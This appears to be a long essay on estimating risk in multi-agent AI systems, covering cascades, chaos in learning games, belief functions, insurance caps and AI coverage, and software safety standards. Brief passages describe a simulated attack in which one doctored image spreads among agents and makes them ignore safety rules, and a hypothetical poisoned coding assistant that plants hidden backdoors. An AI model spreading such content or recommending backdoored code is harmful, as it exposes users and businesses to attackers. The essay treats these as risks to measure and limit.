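Hammond and colleagues studied how errors build up along a chain of rewrites. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote each article eight times in succession, in different styles such as for teenagers or as humour, and answered the questions after each rewrite. Its score fell from about 96 per cent to below 60 per cent, so each rewrite lost, on average, about 6 per cent of the answers that were still right. An analyst could use that rate in an ordinary calculation for a similar chain, though current models may well lose less.

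Malicious instructions can spread in the same way. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and others (2024) simulated networks of up to a million agents that could read text and images. A single doctored image spread from agent to agent and made them ignore their safety rules. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If every affected agent passes the image to one new agent per round, the number of affected agents doubles each round and reaches a million in 20 rounds.

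Groups can also develop biases that their members lack. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put language-model agents into groups of 24 to 200 and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent picked a name from a list, and a pair gained points if their names matched and lost points otherwise. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, but the groups settled on a common name. Some groups consistently favoured certain names even though agents tested alone had no preference. A large enough minority that always chose a different name could switch the whole group to it. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed both the bias and the minority's effect.

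*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulated a larger market in which 100 agents bought for customers and 300 sold for businesses. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Answering quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer.

Each of these experiments measures how often something happens with particular models under particular rules. In a real market, businesses would notice the bias towards first offers and make their agents faster. The developers of the buying agents would then try to correct the bias, so the measured figure would soon be out of date.

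### Adapting to a safeguard

Adding a safeguard against the behaviour of people or AI agents may change that behaviour, whereas installing a second pump doesn't change how often the first one fails.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its share markets. A 5 per cent move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move stopped it for the day. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the circuit breaker set off a wave of selling and that analysts thought the two levels were too low and too close together. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before trading stopped. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, once within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the circuit breaker. Its spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump but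 said that it had done more harm than good. Economists have since disagreed about whether it drew prices towards its limits.

An analyst using a standard event tree would have misjudged such a safeguard. Suppose prices approach a dangerous level on 1 day in 100, and a breaker prevents a crash nine times out of ten. The tree gives a crash on 1 day in 1,000. But if the breaker leads frightened sellers to push prices to that level on 1 day in 20, crashes happen on 1 day in 200. If they do so on 1 day in 5, crashes happen on 1 day in 50, twice as often as with no breaker. The analyst could include the sellers' response but would have to estimate it before anyone had seen the safeguard in use.

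AI agents may adapt faster than investors, and in less familiar ways. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system can find and exploit ways of failing that its designers never considered. They think an assessor must therefore deal with a "time-varying failure surface" rather than a fixed failure rate for each component.

Assessors can still estimate the risk on the condition that the agents keep behaving as they did during the measurements. That may be enough for a company that freezes its models, restricts what they interact with and repeats the measurements after each change. It cannot support a claim about the risk over the next ten years in an open market where thousands of firms keep changing their agents.

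### Chaos in simple games

Agents that learn from one another can be unpredictable even if the rules by which they learn never change. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed this with two simulated players of rock–paper–scissors. Each player gradually shifts towards moves that do better than that player's average. If xᵢ is the share of the time that a player chooses move *i*, the rule is:

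rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − player's average payoff)

The game has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. At this equilibrium, both players choose each move at random a third of the time. In the simulations where one player's gain is the other's loss, the players' strategies keep circling and never settle at the equilibrium. When ties are worth nothing, the circling is regular. When ties favour one player, some starting points lead to chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Three of the five starting points that Sato and colleagues list were chaotic when a tie gave one player a quarter of the value of a win and took the same amount from the other. Four were chaotic when a tie was worth half a win.

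In one of the chaotic cases, a small difference between two starting points grew about 2.7-fold every 20 units of time. If a forecaster measured the starting point to one part in a million, the error would make the forecast useless after roughly 280 units. Measuring it a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast only to about 420 units.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave two players 50 moves each and chose the payoffs at random. The players tended to settle down when their interests were directly opposed and they soon forgot the past. When their interests were less opposed and their memories were longer, their strategies often cycled or became chaotic, so a player might use some move heavily for a while and then almost never. In the chaotic cases, payoffs stayed fairly steady for long periods and then changed in sudden bursts,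 as financial markets do. Sanders and colleagues extended the work to more players and found that the range of conditions under which players reliably settled on one outcome shrank towards nothing as their number grew.

The players in these models follow a simple formula. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, although an agent can adapt through its notes and conversations. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos among the most advanced AI systems.

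### Unpredictable paths and steady frequencies

A chaotic system can still have a calculable risk, as some simple arithmetic shows. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by 4, and repeat. Sequences that start from 0.3 and 0.300001 bear no resemblance to each other after about 20 steps. Yet from almost any starting point, the number is above 0.9 on about 20 per cent of steps in the long run. If 0.9 were a danger level, someone starting from an imperfect measurement could not say whether step 1,000 would be dangerous, but could put the risk at about 20 per cent.

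Weather and climate differ in the same way. A forecaster can't say whether it will freeze in Chicago on a particular day next January, but past Januaries show roughly how many freezing days to expect.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved a similar result for a large population of agents who keep choosing between two options. Suppose the options are two roads, which take equally long when 60 per cent of drivers use the main one. Let *x* be the share on the main road today, and call x / (1 − x) the odds. In the simplest version, all the drivers react alike, and each day they shift towards the road that was faster:

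ln(odds tomorrow) = ln(odds today) − a(x − 0.6)

The number *a* measures how strongly drivers react. Over many days, the logarithm of the odds changes by −*a* times the sum of the daily departures from 60 per cent. Because that logarithm stays within limits, the average departure shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows. The long-run average share of drivers on the main road is therefore 60 per cent, even if *a* is so large that the daily share is chaotic.

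The average can still conceal a loss. In suitable units, the average journey in this model takes 0.24 + (x − 0.6)², where x is the share on the main road. When *a* is about 10, that share alternates between 90 per cent one day and 30 per cent the next. It averages 60 per cent, but the average travel time is 0.33, which is 38 per cent higher than if 60 per cent had used the road every day. Sato and colleagues note that their chaotic players earn the equilibrium payoff on average but with larger swings, so a cautious player would prefer the equilibrium. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* warns against saying that such systems converge because their averages do, and compares this to saying that the moon converges to the earth.

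For risk assessment, the frequency of dangerous extremes matters more than the average. An analyst can estimate that frequency from a chaotic system's record only if the record is long enough to include the rare bursts that Galla and Farmer found, and only if the system stays in the same pattern. Sanders and colleagues saw simulated games that looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so even a long record can describe a phase that is about to end.

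Above all, calculating risk requires the rules of a system to stay the same. Past winters become a poorer guide to future ones as the climate warms, and the rules governing a group of AI agents can change much faster. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), which found chaos even in games where each player has only two moves to choose from, acknowledges that real players would probably change how they learn as they played. AI developers also replace the models themselves. Changing rules are therefore a more serious obstacle to calculation than chaos is.

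### What simulation and cascade models can estimate

Simulation lets analysts try out rules that would be too risky to test on a real market. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market in which mistaken orders drive down a share's price. The researchers compared a price limit, which forbids trades beyond a certain price, with a circuit breaker, which stops trading altogether. With equivalent settings, the two prevented falls about equally well. The researchers caution that they studied only mistaken orders and individual shares, and that a circuit breaker on a whole index can provoke the selling it is meant to stop.

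A simulation can reveal interactions that nobody had listed and estimate how often they happen under the analyst's rules, but it doesn't give the probability that those rules are right. Running it with advanced AI agents is also expensive. By the rule of three, an analyst needs 30,000 runs without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 ends in one. With 100 agents that each call a language model 50 times per run, that takes 150 million calls. Hammond and colleagues suggest substituting smaller models, but somebody would first have to show that these behave like the originals.

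Cascade models are cheaper because they ignore most of what agents do and follow only how failures spread. If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, and *R* is below 1, a single initial failure leads to this many in total:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

An *R* of 0.5 gives 2 failures, one of 0.9 gives 10, and one of 0.99 gives 100. When *R* is above 1, a single failure can spread through most of the network. The program in the flash crash example follows the same formula, with *R* equal to 0.09*m*.

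The total number of failures is very sensitive to *R* when *R* is close to 1. If an analyst knows only that *R* is between 0.8 and 1.1, the outcome could be anything from an average of five failures to the collapse of the network. The model is more useful for comparing designs, since cutting links between agents or checking their messages lowers *R*. It can also show which links matter most. Hammond and colleagues note that in power grids, the lines most likely to bring down the network are not always the largest or most heavily loaded.

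### Looking for unsafe interactions

Nancy Leveson, who had tested independently written programs with John Knight, later developed a method for accidents in which no part breaks. It is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and Touzet and colleagues include it among the methods they would adapt to AI. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, then draw who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. For every command, they ask four questions:

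- Could it be dangerous not to give the command?
- Could it be dangerous to give it?
- Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- Could it stop too soon or go on too long?

They then look for reasons why a controller might do any of these things. An analyst applying the method to the flash crash would examine the command "sell". Selling is dangerous when there are hardly any buyers, and the mutual fund's program could keep selling then because it took account of volume but not price. The analyst could recommend that the program stop when the price drops sharply or buyers disappear, without needing to know how often that will happen.

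For the same reason, a company cannot use STPA to work out whether the remaining risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Leveson does not see this as a defect, because she doubts that probabilities for software errors and human decisions mean much. But a company that finds 50 unsafe interactions and can afford to fix only ten still has to judge which matter most. STPA also depends on a diagram of who controls what, so agents that make new contacts by themselves can undermine it too.

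### Limiting the interaction

Designers can also make a system easier to analyse by restricting what its agents can do to one another. The five-second pause in 2010 was one such restriction. CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, points out that the contract stopped falling when the pause began, while the share market, which had no such pause, kept falling. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the share market provides a rough comparison.

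American regulators later introduced a similar safeguard for individual shares. Most shares in large companies may not trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over roughly the last five minutes. If that average is $25, trades must stay between $23.75 and $26.25. Trading in a share stops for five minutes if the best offer to sell stays at the lower limit, or the best offer to buy stays at the upper limit, for 15 seconds.

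The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, which runs the scheme, records 10,763 of these pauses in 2025, up from 8,787 in 2024. Prices reached a limit about 97,000 times that year, and about 11 per cent of those cases led to a pause. With so many events, analysts can estimate how often pauses happen, although the 22 per cent rise in a year shows that the frequency is not steady. The counts do not measure how many crashes the scheme prevented. The limits also move with the average price, so a share can still lose far more than 5 per cent in a day if it falls in steps.

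Hammond and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI agents, such as enforced pauses, limits on how many agents may interact, and rules about when companies may update their models. A spending cap would be even simpler. If a company lets each of 100 agents spend at most £1,000 an hour, the group cannot spend more than £100,000 an hour, however the agents influence one another. This limit holds only if the software enforcing the cap works and the agents cannot get round it. The cap also does not limit harm that involves no spending, such as leaking customers' data.

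## What can be calculated without a single probability?

A spending cap on a group of AI agents limits the loss even if nobody knows how likely the agents are to overspend. Mathematicians and insurers can also replace a single probability with a range, or compare options without deciding how likely each outcome is. These methods need less evidence than a single probability does, but they usually give a vaguer answer.

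### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a six-sided die with only three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The visible faces suggest a 1/3 probability of rolling a star, but that number doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

Belief functions keep the unknown half separate. The statistician Arthur Dempster and the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed them in the 1960s and 1970s, so the method is also called Dempster–Shafer theory. An analyst divides one unit of evidence among sets of outcomes. If the die is fair, each face carries 1/6:

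- {star}: 1/6, from the face with a star
- {blank}: 2/6, from the two blank faces
- {star, blank}: 3/6, from the unseen faces, which could be either

Belief in a star counts only the evidence that guarantees a star, which is 1/6. Its plausibility counts all the evidence that allows one, which is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6. In general, if *m*(B) is the evidence assigned to a set B, then for any claim A:

Bel(A) = total *m*(B) for every set B that lies entirely inside A

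Pl(A) = total *m*(B) for every set B that overlaps A = 1 − Bel(not A)

The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. If someone inspected every face of the die, both numbers would equal the ordinary probability. In Ellsberg's urn, red has a belief and a plausibility of 1/3, while black has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 2/3.

Lohn applies the method to a study in which sceptics put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1 per cent and a more worried group put it at 25 per cent. He shows that the two groups could have equally strong evidence for extinction:

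| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Worried | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

The probability here is the evidence for extinction divided by all the evidence for or against it. On these numbers, the groups would disagree only about the evidence against extinction and about how much they don't know. But nobody asked the groups for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest they also disagree about the evidence for extinction.

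Turning belief back into a probability requires another assumption. Lohn's formula assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. If an analyst instead splits the unknown part equally between the two outcomes, the die has a 5/12 chance of showing a star, and the worried group's probability doubles to about 50 per cent.

Lohn expects that high plausibility figures for AI catastrophes may motivate stronger policies. Those figures alone would not justify such policies, because any claim is highly plausible in this sense when there is little evidence against it. For example, the claim that AI will save humanity from extinction might be just as plausible.

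### Combining experts who disagree

Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who invented fuzzy logic, argued that it can give absurd results. In his example, one doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1 per cent to a brain tumour. Another is 99 per cent sure that it is concussion and also gives 1 per cent to a tumour. The rule multiplies each part of the first doctor's evidence by each part of the second's:

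| | Concussion (0.99) | Tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **Meningitis (0.99)** | Contradiction: 0.9801 | Contradiction: 0.0099 |
| **Tumour (0.01)** | Contradiction: 0.0099 | Tumour: 0.0001 |

It then discards the contradictions and scales up what remains to total 100 per cent. The only diagnosis left is a tumour, so the combined belief in it is 100 per cent, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

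One response, proposed by Ronald Yager, an American researcher on uncertainty, is to change the rule so that contradictions count as ignorance. The belief in a tumour is then 0.01 per cent and its plausibility is 100 per cent. This is less absurd, but the range is too wide to help the patient much.

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs instead. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis no chance, so if both are perfectly reliable, a tumour is the only possibility left. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if the doctors' figures count as independent evidence. Since no doctor is perfectly reliable, Shafer moves part of each doctor's evidence to ignorance before combining the two. If each doctor is 90 per cent reliable, Dempster's rule then gives a belief of 47 per cent in meningitis, 47 per cent in concussion and 1 per cent in a tumour. The result is sensible, but somebody has to estimate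 how reliable each doctor is.

The same choices affect AI forecasts, even when the experts' opinions are less extreme. Lohn considers two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident that there will be a catastrophe. He calculates the combined result for several ways of treating the other 85 and 80 per cent:

| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
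| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30 per cent reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |

The belief ranges from 3 to 32 per cent, although the experts' confidence in a catastrophe stays the same. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask experts to rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the evidence against one. Analysts would then no longer have to guess what the remainder means, but would still have to choose a rule. Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which is false if they have read the same papers. Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging in that case.

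He concedes that the choice of rules is an important weakness and that belief may be no easier to estimate than probability. The method's main benefit may be the second question, which anyone can ask without the mathematics.

### Bounds on a probability

Suppose two barriers protect the public from a hazard, and each fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, they fail together 1 time in 10,000. If an analyst knows nothing about how the failures are related, the two barriers might never fail together, or every failure of one might also be a failure of the other. The chance that both fail is therefore somewhere between 0 and 1 in 100. For any two events with probabilities *p* and *q*:

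the larger of 0 and p + q − 1 ≤ P(both) ≤ the smaller of p and q

A third barrier with the same failure rate would not lower the upper bound, because all three might share one weakness. Knowing how failures of the original two barriers are related can narrow the bounds. If the analyst can show that at most a tenth of one barrier's failures coincide with the other's, the upper bound falls to 1 in 1,000. Showing that one barrier's failure never makes the other's less likely raises the lower bound to 1 in 10,000.

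Dependence matters much less when either failure alone is enough to cause harm. The chance that at least one of the two barriers fails is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, however their failures are related. An analyst short of time should therefore study the dependence between backups first.

Engineers also put bounds on whole probability curves. They draw an upper and a lower curve, together called a probability box, and the true curve must lie between them. They have used such boxes for problems ranging from asteroid impacts to water pollution from fracking.

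The bank whose daily results have a standard deviation of £1 million would lose more than £5 million once in 3.5 million days under the bell curve and once in 617 days under the fat-tailed curve. If the bank knows only the standard deviation and that its average result is zero, a theorem that holds for a curve of any shape still limits such losses to at most 1 day in 26. The bank can rely on that limit without choosing a curve. The drawback of this caution is that the bank would have to prepare for such losses as if they happened that often, when they may be far rarer.

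A bound calculated from a standard deviation needs the right value, and a short record without any extreme days may make it too low. The barriers' failure rates are estimates too. With bounds, an analyst doesn't have to assume independence or a convenient distribution without evidence, but bounds can't correct a wrong input or add a missing scenario.

### Caps on losses

An insurer can limit its losses from an event whose probability it can't even bound. In August 2026 Gen Re, a company that insures other insurers, published a hypothetical example. An insurer sells 10,000 policies against cyberattacks, with a limit of $2 million each and an average premium of $15,000, so it collects $150 million a year. It knows from its records that about 200 policyholders a year suffer an ordinary incident costing $250,000 on average, so it can expect to pay about $50 million a year.

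Now suppose that 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and someone has poisoned its underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden way in for attackers. No insurer has a record of such an event. But the insurer can multiply the number of affected policies by the most it would pay on each:

- At the full limit: 4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion
- With a limit of $100,000 for losses from shared software: 4,000 × $100,000 = $400 million

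The lower cap is the same whether the event is likely or almost impossible. With the $50 million of ordinary claims, the insurer would pay $450 million, or three times its yearly premiums. Many reinsurance contracts for cyber policies stop paying at roughly that point.

The $400 million figure depends on a correct count of who uses which supplier. If the insurer has overlooked a supplier that serves all 10,000 policyholders, the cap is $1 billion. The cap also applies to each event separately, so two poisoned models could cost twice as much. And a court might decide that the lower limit doesn't cover a particular attack.

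The cap limits the insurer's loss but doesn't reduce the total damage. If each of the 4,000 companies lost $2 million, the damage would be $8 billion, and the companies would bear $7.6 billion of it themselves. Gen Re has an interest in recommending such limits because, as a reinsurer, it pays part of insurers' losses.

With a cap, the insurer can calculate whether it would survive the poisoning, but it also needs a probability to work out what to charge and whether the policies are worth selling. If the poisoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, covering it costs $100 per exposed policy on average. If the chance is 1 in 10, the average cost is $10,000, or two-thirds of the premium.

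### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their decisions are some evidence about which AI risks people can price. For years, ordinary business policies covered many losses from AI because they didn't mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how that began to change in January 2026, when the organisation that writes standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. One excludes injury and damage "arising out of" such AI from general liability policies.

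Interest in AI exclusions spread quickly among insurers. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026), a September analysis from a Washington think tank, counts more than 60 insurers that filed for them in 2026. It also cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI-related damages. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, however, and AIG, one of those that filed, has no current plans to use its own. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

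The simplest explanation for the exclusions is that nobody can calculate the risk. CSIS reports that the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and found that it failed three and strained five. The failures CSIS discusses concern the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the insurer's lack of information about its customers. To show that AI has no stable average loss, CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot cost an airline, the $25 million that an engineering firm lost to a deepfake fraud, and the $1.5 billion that the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright case.

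These are three different risks. An insurer that put kitchen fires, electrocutions and power cuts in one "electricity" category would also find no stable average. Some of the difficulty comes from grouping unlike cases, as Knight might have pointed out, and insurers can reduce it by covering narrower risks.

Insurers may also refuse a risk that they can calculate. A 1 in 100 chance each year of losing $10 billion costs $100 million a year on average, but an insurer with $1 billion can't cover it at any price because one event would bankrupt it. American nuclear reactors show how the size of a possible loss can matter more than whether the risk can be calculated. Every plant has a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), yet Congress has extended the special federal liability scheme for nuclear accidents to 2065. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, worries that one AI provider's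 mistake could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

Anthropic gave a similar warning in October 2026, in the filing for its planned sale of shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the filing mentions a possible lack of expertise. The warning is mainly about the size of the loss and gives no probability. It is weak evidence, because companies use these filings to warn investors about almost anything that might go wrong, which protects them from later lawsuits.

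Another possibility is that customers could assess the risk but insurers lack the information to do so. Customers know which models they use and how carefully they check the output. If the insurer charges everyone an average price, careful companies may leave and reckless ones may stay. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed 144 people there and found that their views on AI mostly rested on opinion and that insurers collected little data on how customers used it. CSIS wants independent inspectors and a national database of AI incidents, which would help if missing information is the main problem.

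Exclusions can also be good business. Lyons compares them with those of about twenty years ago, when insurers removed cyberattacks from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for them. Trout, who works for the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, notes that AI exclusions create openings for companies like it.

Several insurers already sell cover for AI, and most of it is narrow:

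- Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system does worse. It has evaluated and insured a tool that screens mortgages.
- Armilla covers mistakes and poor performance, up to $25 million per customer.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million per customer.
- AXA XL covers some risks for companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not for companies that use a service such as ChatGPT.
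- Mosaic covers some software with AI built in but not large language models, according to Futurism. One of its managers called the risk "too much of a black box".

Munich Re can count a mortgage tool's errors much as the insurers Knight described counted fires. The other policies are weaker evidence that anyone knows the probabilities, because a $25 million limit lets an insurer experiment without risking its survival. Keynes made the same point about Lloyd's, where underwriters quoted prices for almost anything.

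Some of the uncertainty will probably persist even with better information. Insurers price cyber policies from past claims, but a speaker quoted in Insurance Times thinks those claims no longer predict future ones, because AI has cut the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it from months to minutes. Market evidence suggests that insurers can price measurable errors by a known system but struggle with failures of widely shared models. It can't show how much of this difficulty comes from unknown probabilities and how much from the size of the loss.

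### Choosing without probabilities

People who can't price a risk still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose a company is considering an AI agent that pays its invoices. It could give the agent free rein, cap its spending, or not use it. The company doesn't know how likely the agent is to have a serious fault, but it can estimate the results in millions of pounds:

| Option | Agent works well | Agent has a serious fault | Greatest regret |
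|---|---|---|---|
| Free rein | +10 | −190 | 190 |
| Capped spending | +8 | −8 | 8 |
| Don't use it | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The regret of an option is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same case. If the agent works well, capping its spending gains the company £8 million when it could have gained £10 million, a regret of £2 million. If the agent is faulty, the company loses £8 million with the cap when it could have lost nothing, a regret of £8 million. Under minimax regret, a rule Savage proposed in 1951, the company chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest, which here is the cap. A company that looked only at the worst result of each option would not use the agent.

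The company can also calculate how much the unknown probability matters. If it wants the highest average gain, free rein is best when the chance of a fault is below 1 in 92, the cap is best between 1 in 92 and 1 in 2, and not using the agent is best above that. Someone who thinks the chance is 2 per cent and someone who thinks it is 40 per cent can therefore agree on the cap.

Robust decision making extends this idea to problems with many unknowns. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set it out in 2003. Analysts using it work through these steps:

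1. List several possible plans and the facts that nobody knows.
2. Use a computer to test each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those facts.
3. Find what the combinations in which a plan fails have in common.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.
5. Let the people responsible judge whether the remaining weaknesses are acceptable.

RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in southern California. They found that the agency's existing plan did badly when rainfall dropped, climate change cut the supply of imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then consider remedies such as recycling more water, and watch for signs that they were needed, without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

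A plan that fails in 3 per cent of the computer's runs doesn't necessarily have a 3 per cent chance of failing, because the analysts chose the combinations, and the real world may be more likely to produce some than others. Decision-makers usually still need probabilities in the last step, when they choose which weaknesses are worth paying to remove.

### When the list decides the answer

All these methods depend on which cases and options people list. Suppose somebody at the company points out that the agent might leak customers' data, which would cost £100 million with or without a spending cap. The greatest regret of the capped option rises from 8 to 100, so the minimax-regret choice is now not to use the agent. The choice would be the same even if the chance of a leak were 1 in a billion, because the rule ignores probabilities. People can therefore block almost any plan by listing a bad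 enough outcome, or make a plan look safe by leaving one out.

Adding an option can change the answer too, even if nobody would choose it. The original table could include another option, training extra clerks to handle other companies' invoices, which would lose the company £10 million if the agent works well and gain it £5 million if such agents turn out to be faulty. Its greatest regret is 20, so the company would reject it under the rule. But it also raises the best available result in the faulty case from 0 to 5, which raises the greatest regret of the cap from 8 to 13. The greatest regret of not using the agent is still 10, so under the rule the company should now choose not to use it. The American statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. A defender of the rule can answer that regret naturally depends on what a person could have done instead, but it is odd for an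 option that the company rejects to change its choice between the other two.

Robust decision making handles a longer list better. Its users can see that a leak is the capped plan's weak point and deny the agent access to customers' data instead of giving up the plan. They still can't test a plan against something nobody has thought of.

Finally, even a narrow range can leave a decision unsettled if it includes a point at which the best choice changes. For the invoice agent, that point is 1 in 92, or about 1.1 per cent. A range from 2 to 40 per cent lies entirely above it, which settles whether to impose the cap. If the range is 0.1 to 5 per cent, the company still doesn't know. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 92 such agents have a serious fault, it would need records of about 276 comparable agents, none of which had a serious fault.

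## What can engineers responsibly claim about a system they cannot fully analyse?

A company that lets an AI agent pay its invoices has to tell its auditors and insurers how safe the agent is, even if it can't say whether the chance of a serious fault is 0.1 or 5 per cent. Engineers who write software for aircraft and power stations have had this problem for decades. They usually show how carefully they worked, but they disagree about whether to also estimate the chance of a serious fault.

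### Standards that prescribe methods

RTCA, an American standards body, published the current standard for airliner software, DO-178C, in 2011. Developers who use it first ask how much harm a software failure could do. Software belongs to Level A if its failure could destroy the aircraft, and to Level E if its failure cannot affect safety. The level determines how much work the developers must do and document, from 71 objectives at Level A to 26 at Level D and none at Level E.

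The levels have different testing rules. For example, a line of code might start a reactor's emergency pumps if the water level is below 2 or the pressure is below 50. At Level C, the tests must run every line of the program. At Level B, they must also make each decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself, which takes three tests here: one with both readings normal, one with only the water low, and one with only the pressure low. Like a proof, these tests cannot show whether 2 is the right threshold for the water level.

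None of this work produces a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, does attach numbers to its four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for a system that runs all the time |
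|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers assign a level to a safety function, such as opening a relief valve when a tank overheats, and any software that helps carry out the function inherits the level and its target. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that the standard recommends development methods but doesn't require anyone to show that the software meets the target. They knew of very few cases in which developers had demonstrated this to an assessor, and thought developers should do so routinely.

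A certificate under either standard therefore describes what the developers did. This is evidence about how often the software will fail, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the people who rely on IEC 61508 had not agreed on what compliance shows about a finished system. They blamed a lack of records. For example, nobody counts how often a program turns out to lack a property that engineers had "proved" it has.

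The best evidence for the aviation standard is the record of the airliners. According to Daniels and Tudor, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021, and in nearly 30 years no airliner carrying passengers had been destroyed because software written to the standard failed to meet its requirements. That record is impressive, but it leaves out accidents caused by software that met dangerous requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed this way in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Passengers need to know how often aircraft crash, whether the mistake was in the software or in its requirements.

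### Should software have a failure rate?

Daniels and Tudor would stop using failure rates for most software. Metal parts wear out and vary from one to the next, they argue, but a program does the same thing whenever the circumstances are the same. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. A tester who stopped one run earlier would have seen no failures, even though the next run was certain to fail. They recommend mathematical proof where practical, backed by testing. Tudor's company sells tools for such proofs, but that doesn't weaken the overflow example.

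In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a program always fails in the same circumstances. But they argue that nobody knows beforehand which circumstances those are or when they will arise, and that probability can describe this ignorance.

Another of Daniels and Tudor's examples shows what is right in each position. A program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016 and works for 35,040 hours, until the next leap day. A tester could use the rule of three to claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 11,680 hours. One failure every four years is well within that limit, so the claim is true. But if 1,000 copies had run side by side, the tester would have counted 35 million hours without failure and claimed less than one failure in about 12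 million hours. That claim would be wrong by a factor of more than 300, because the copies share a calendar and would all fail on the same day.

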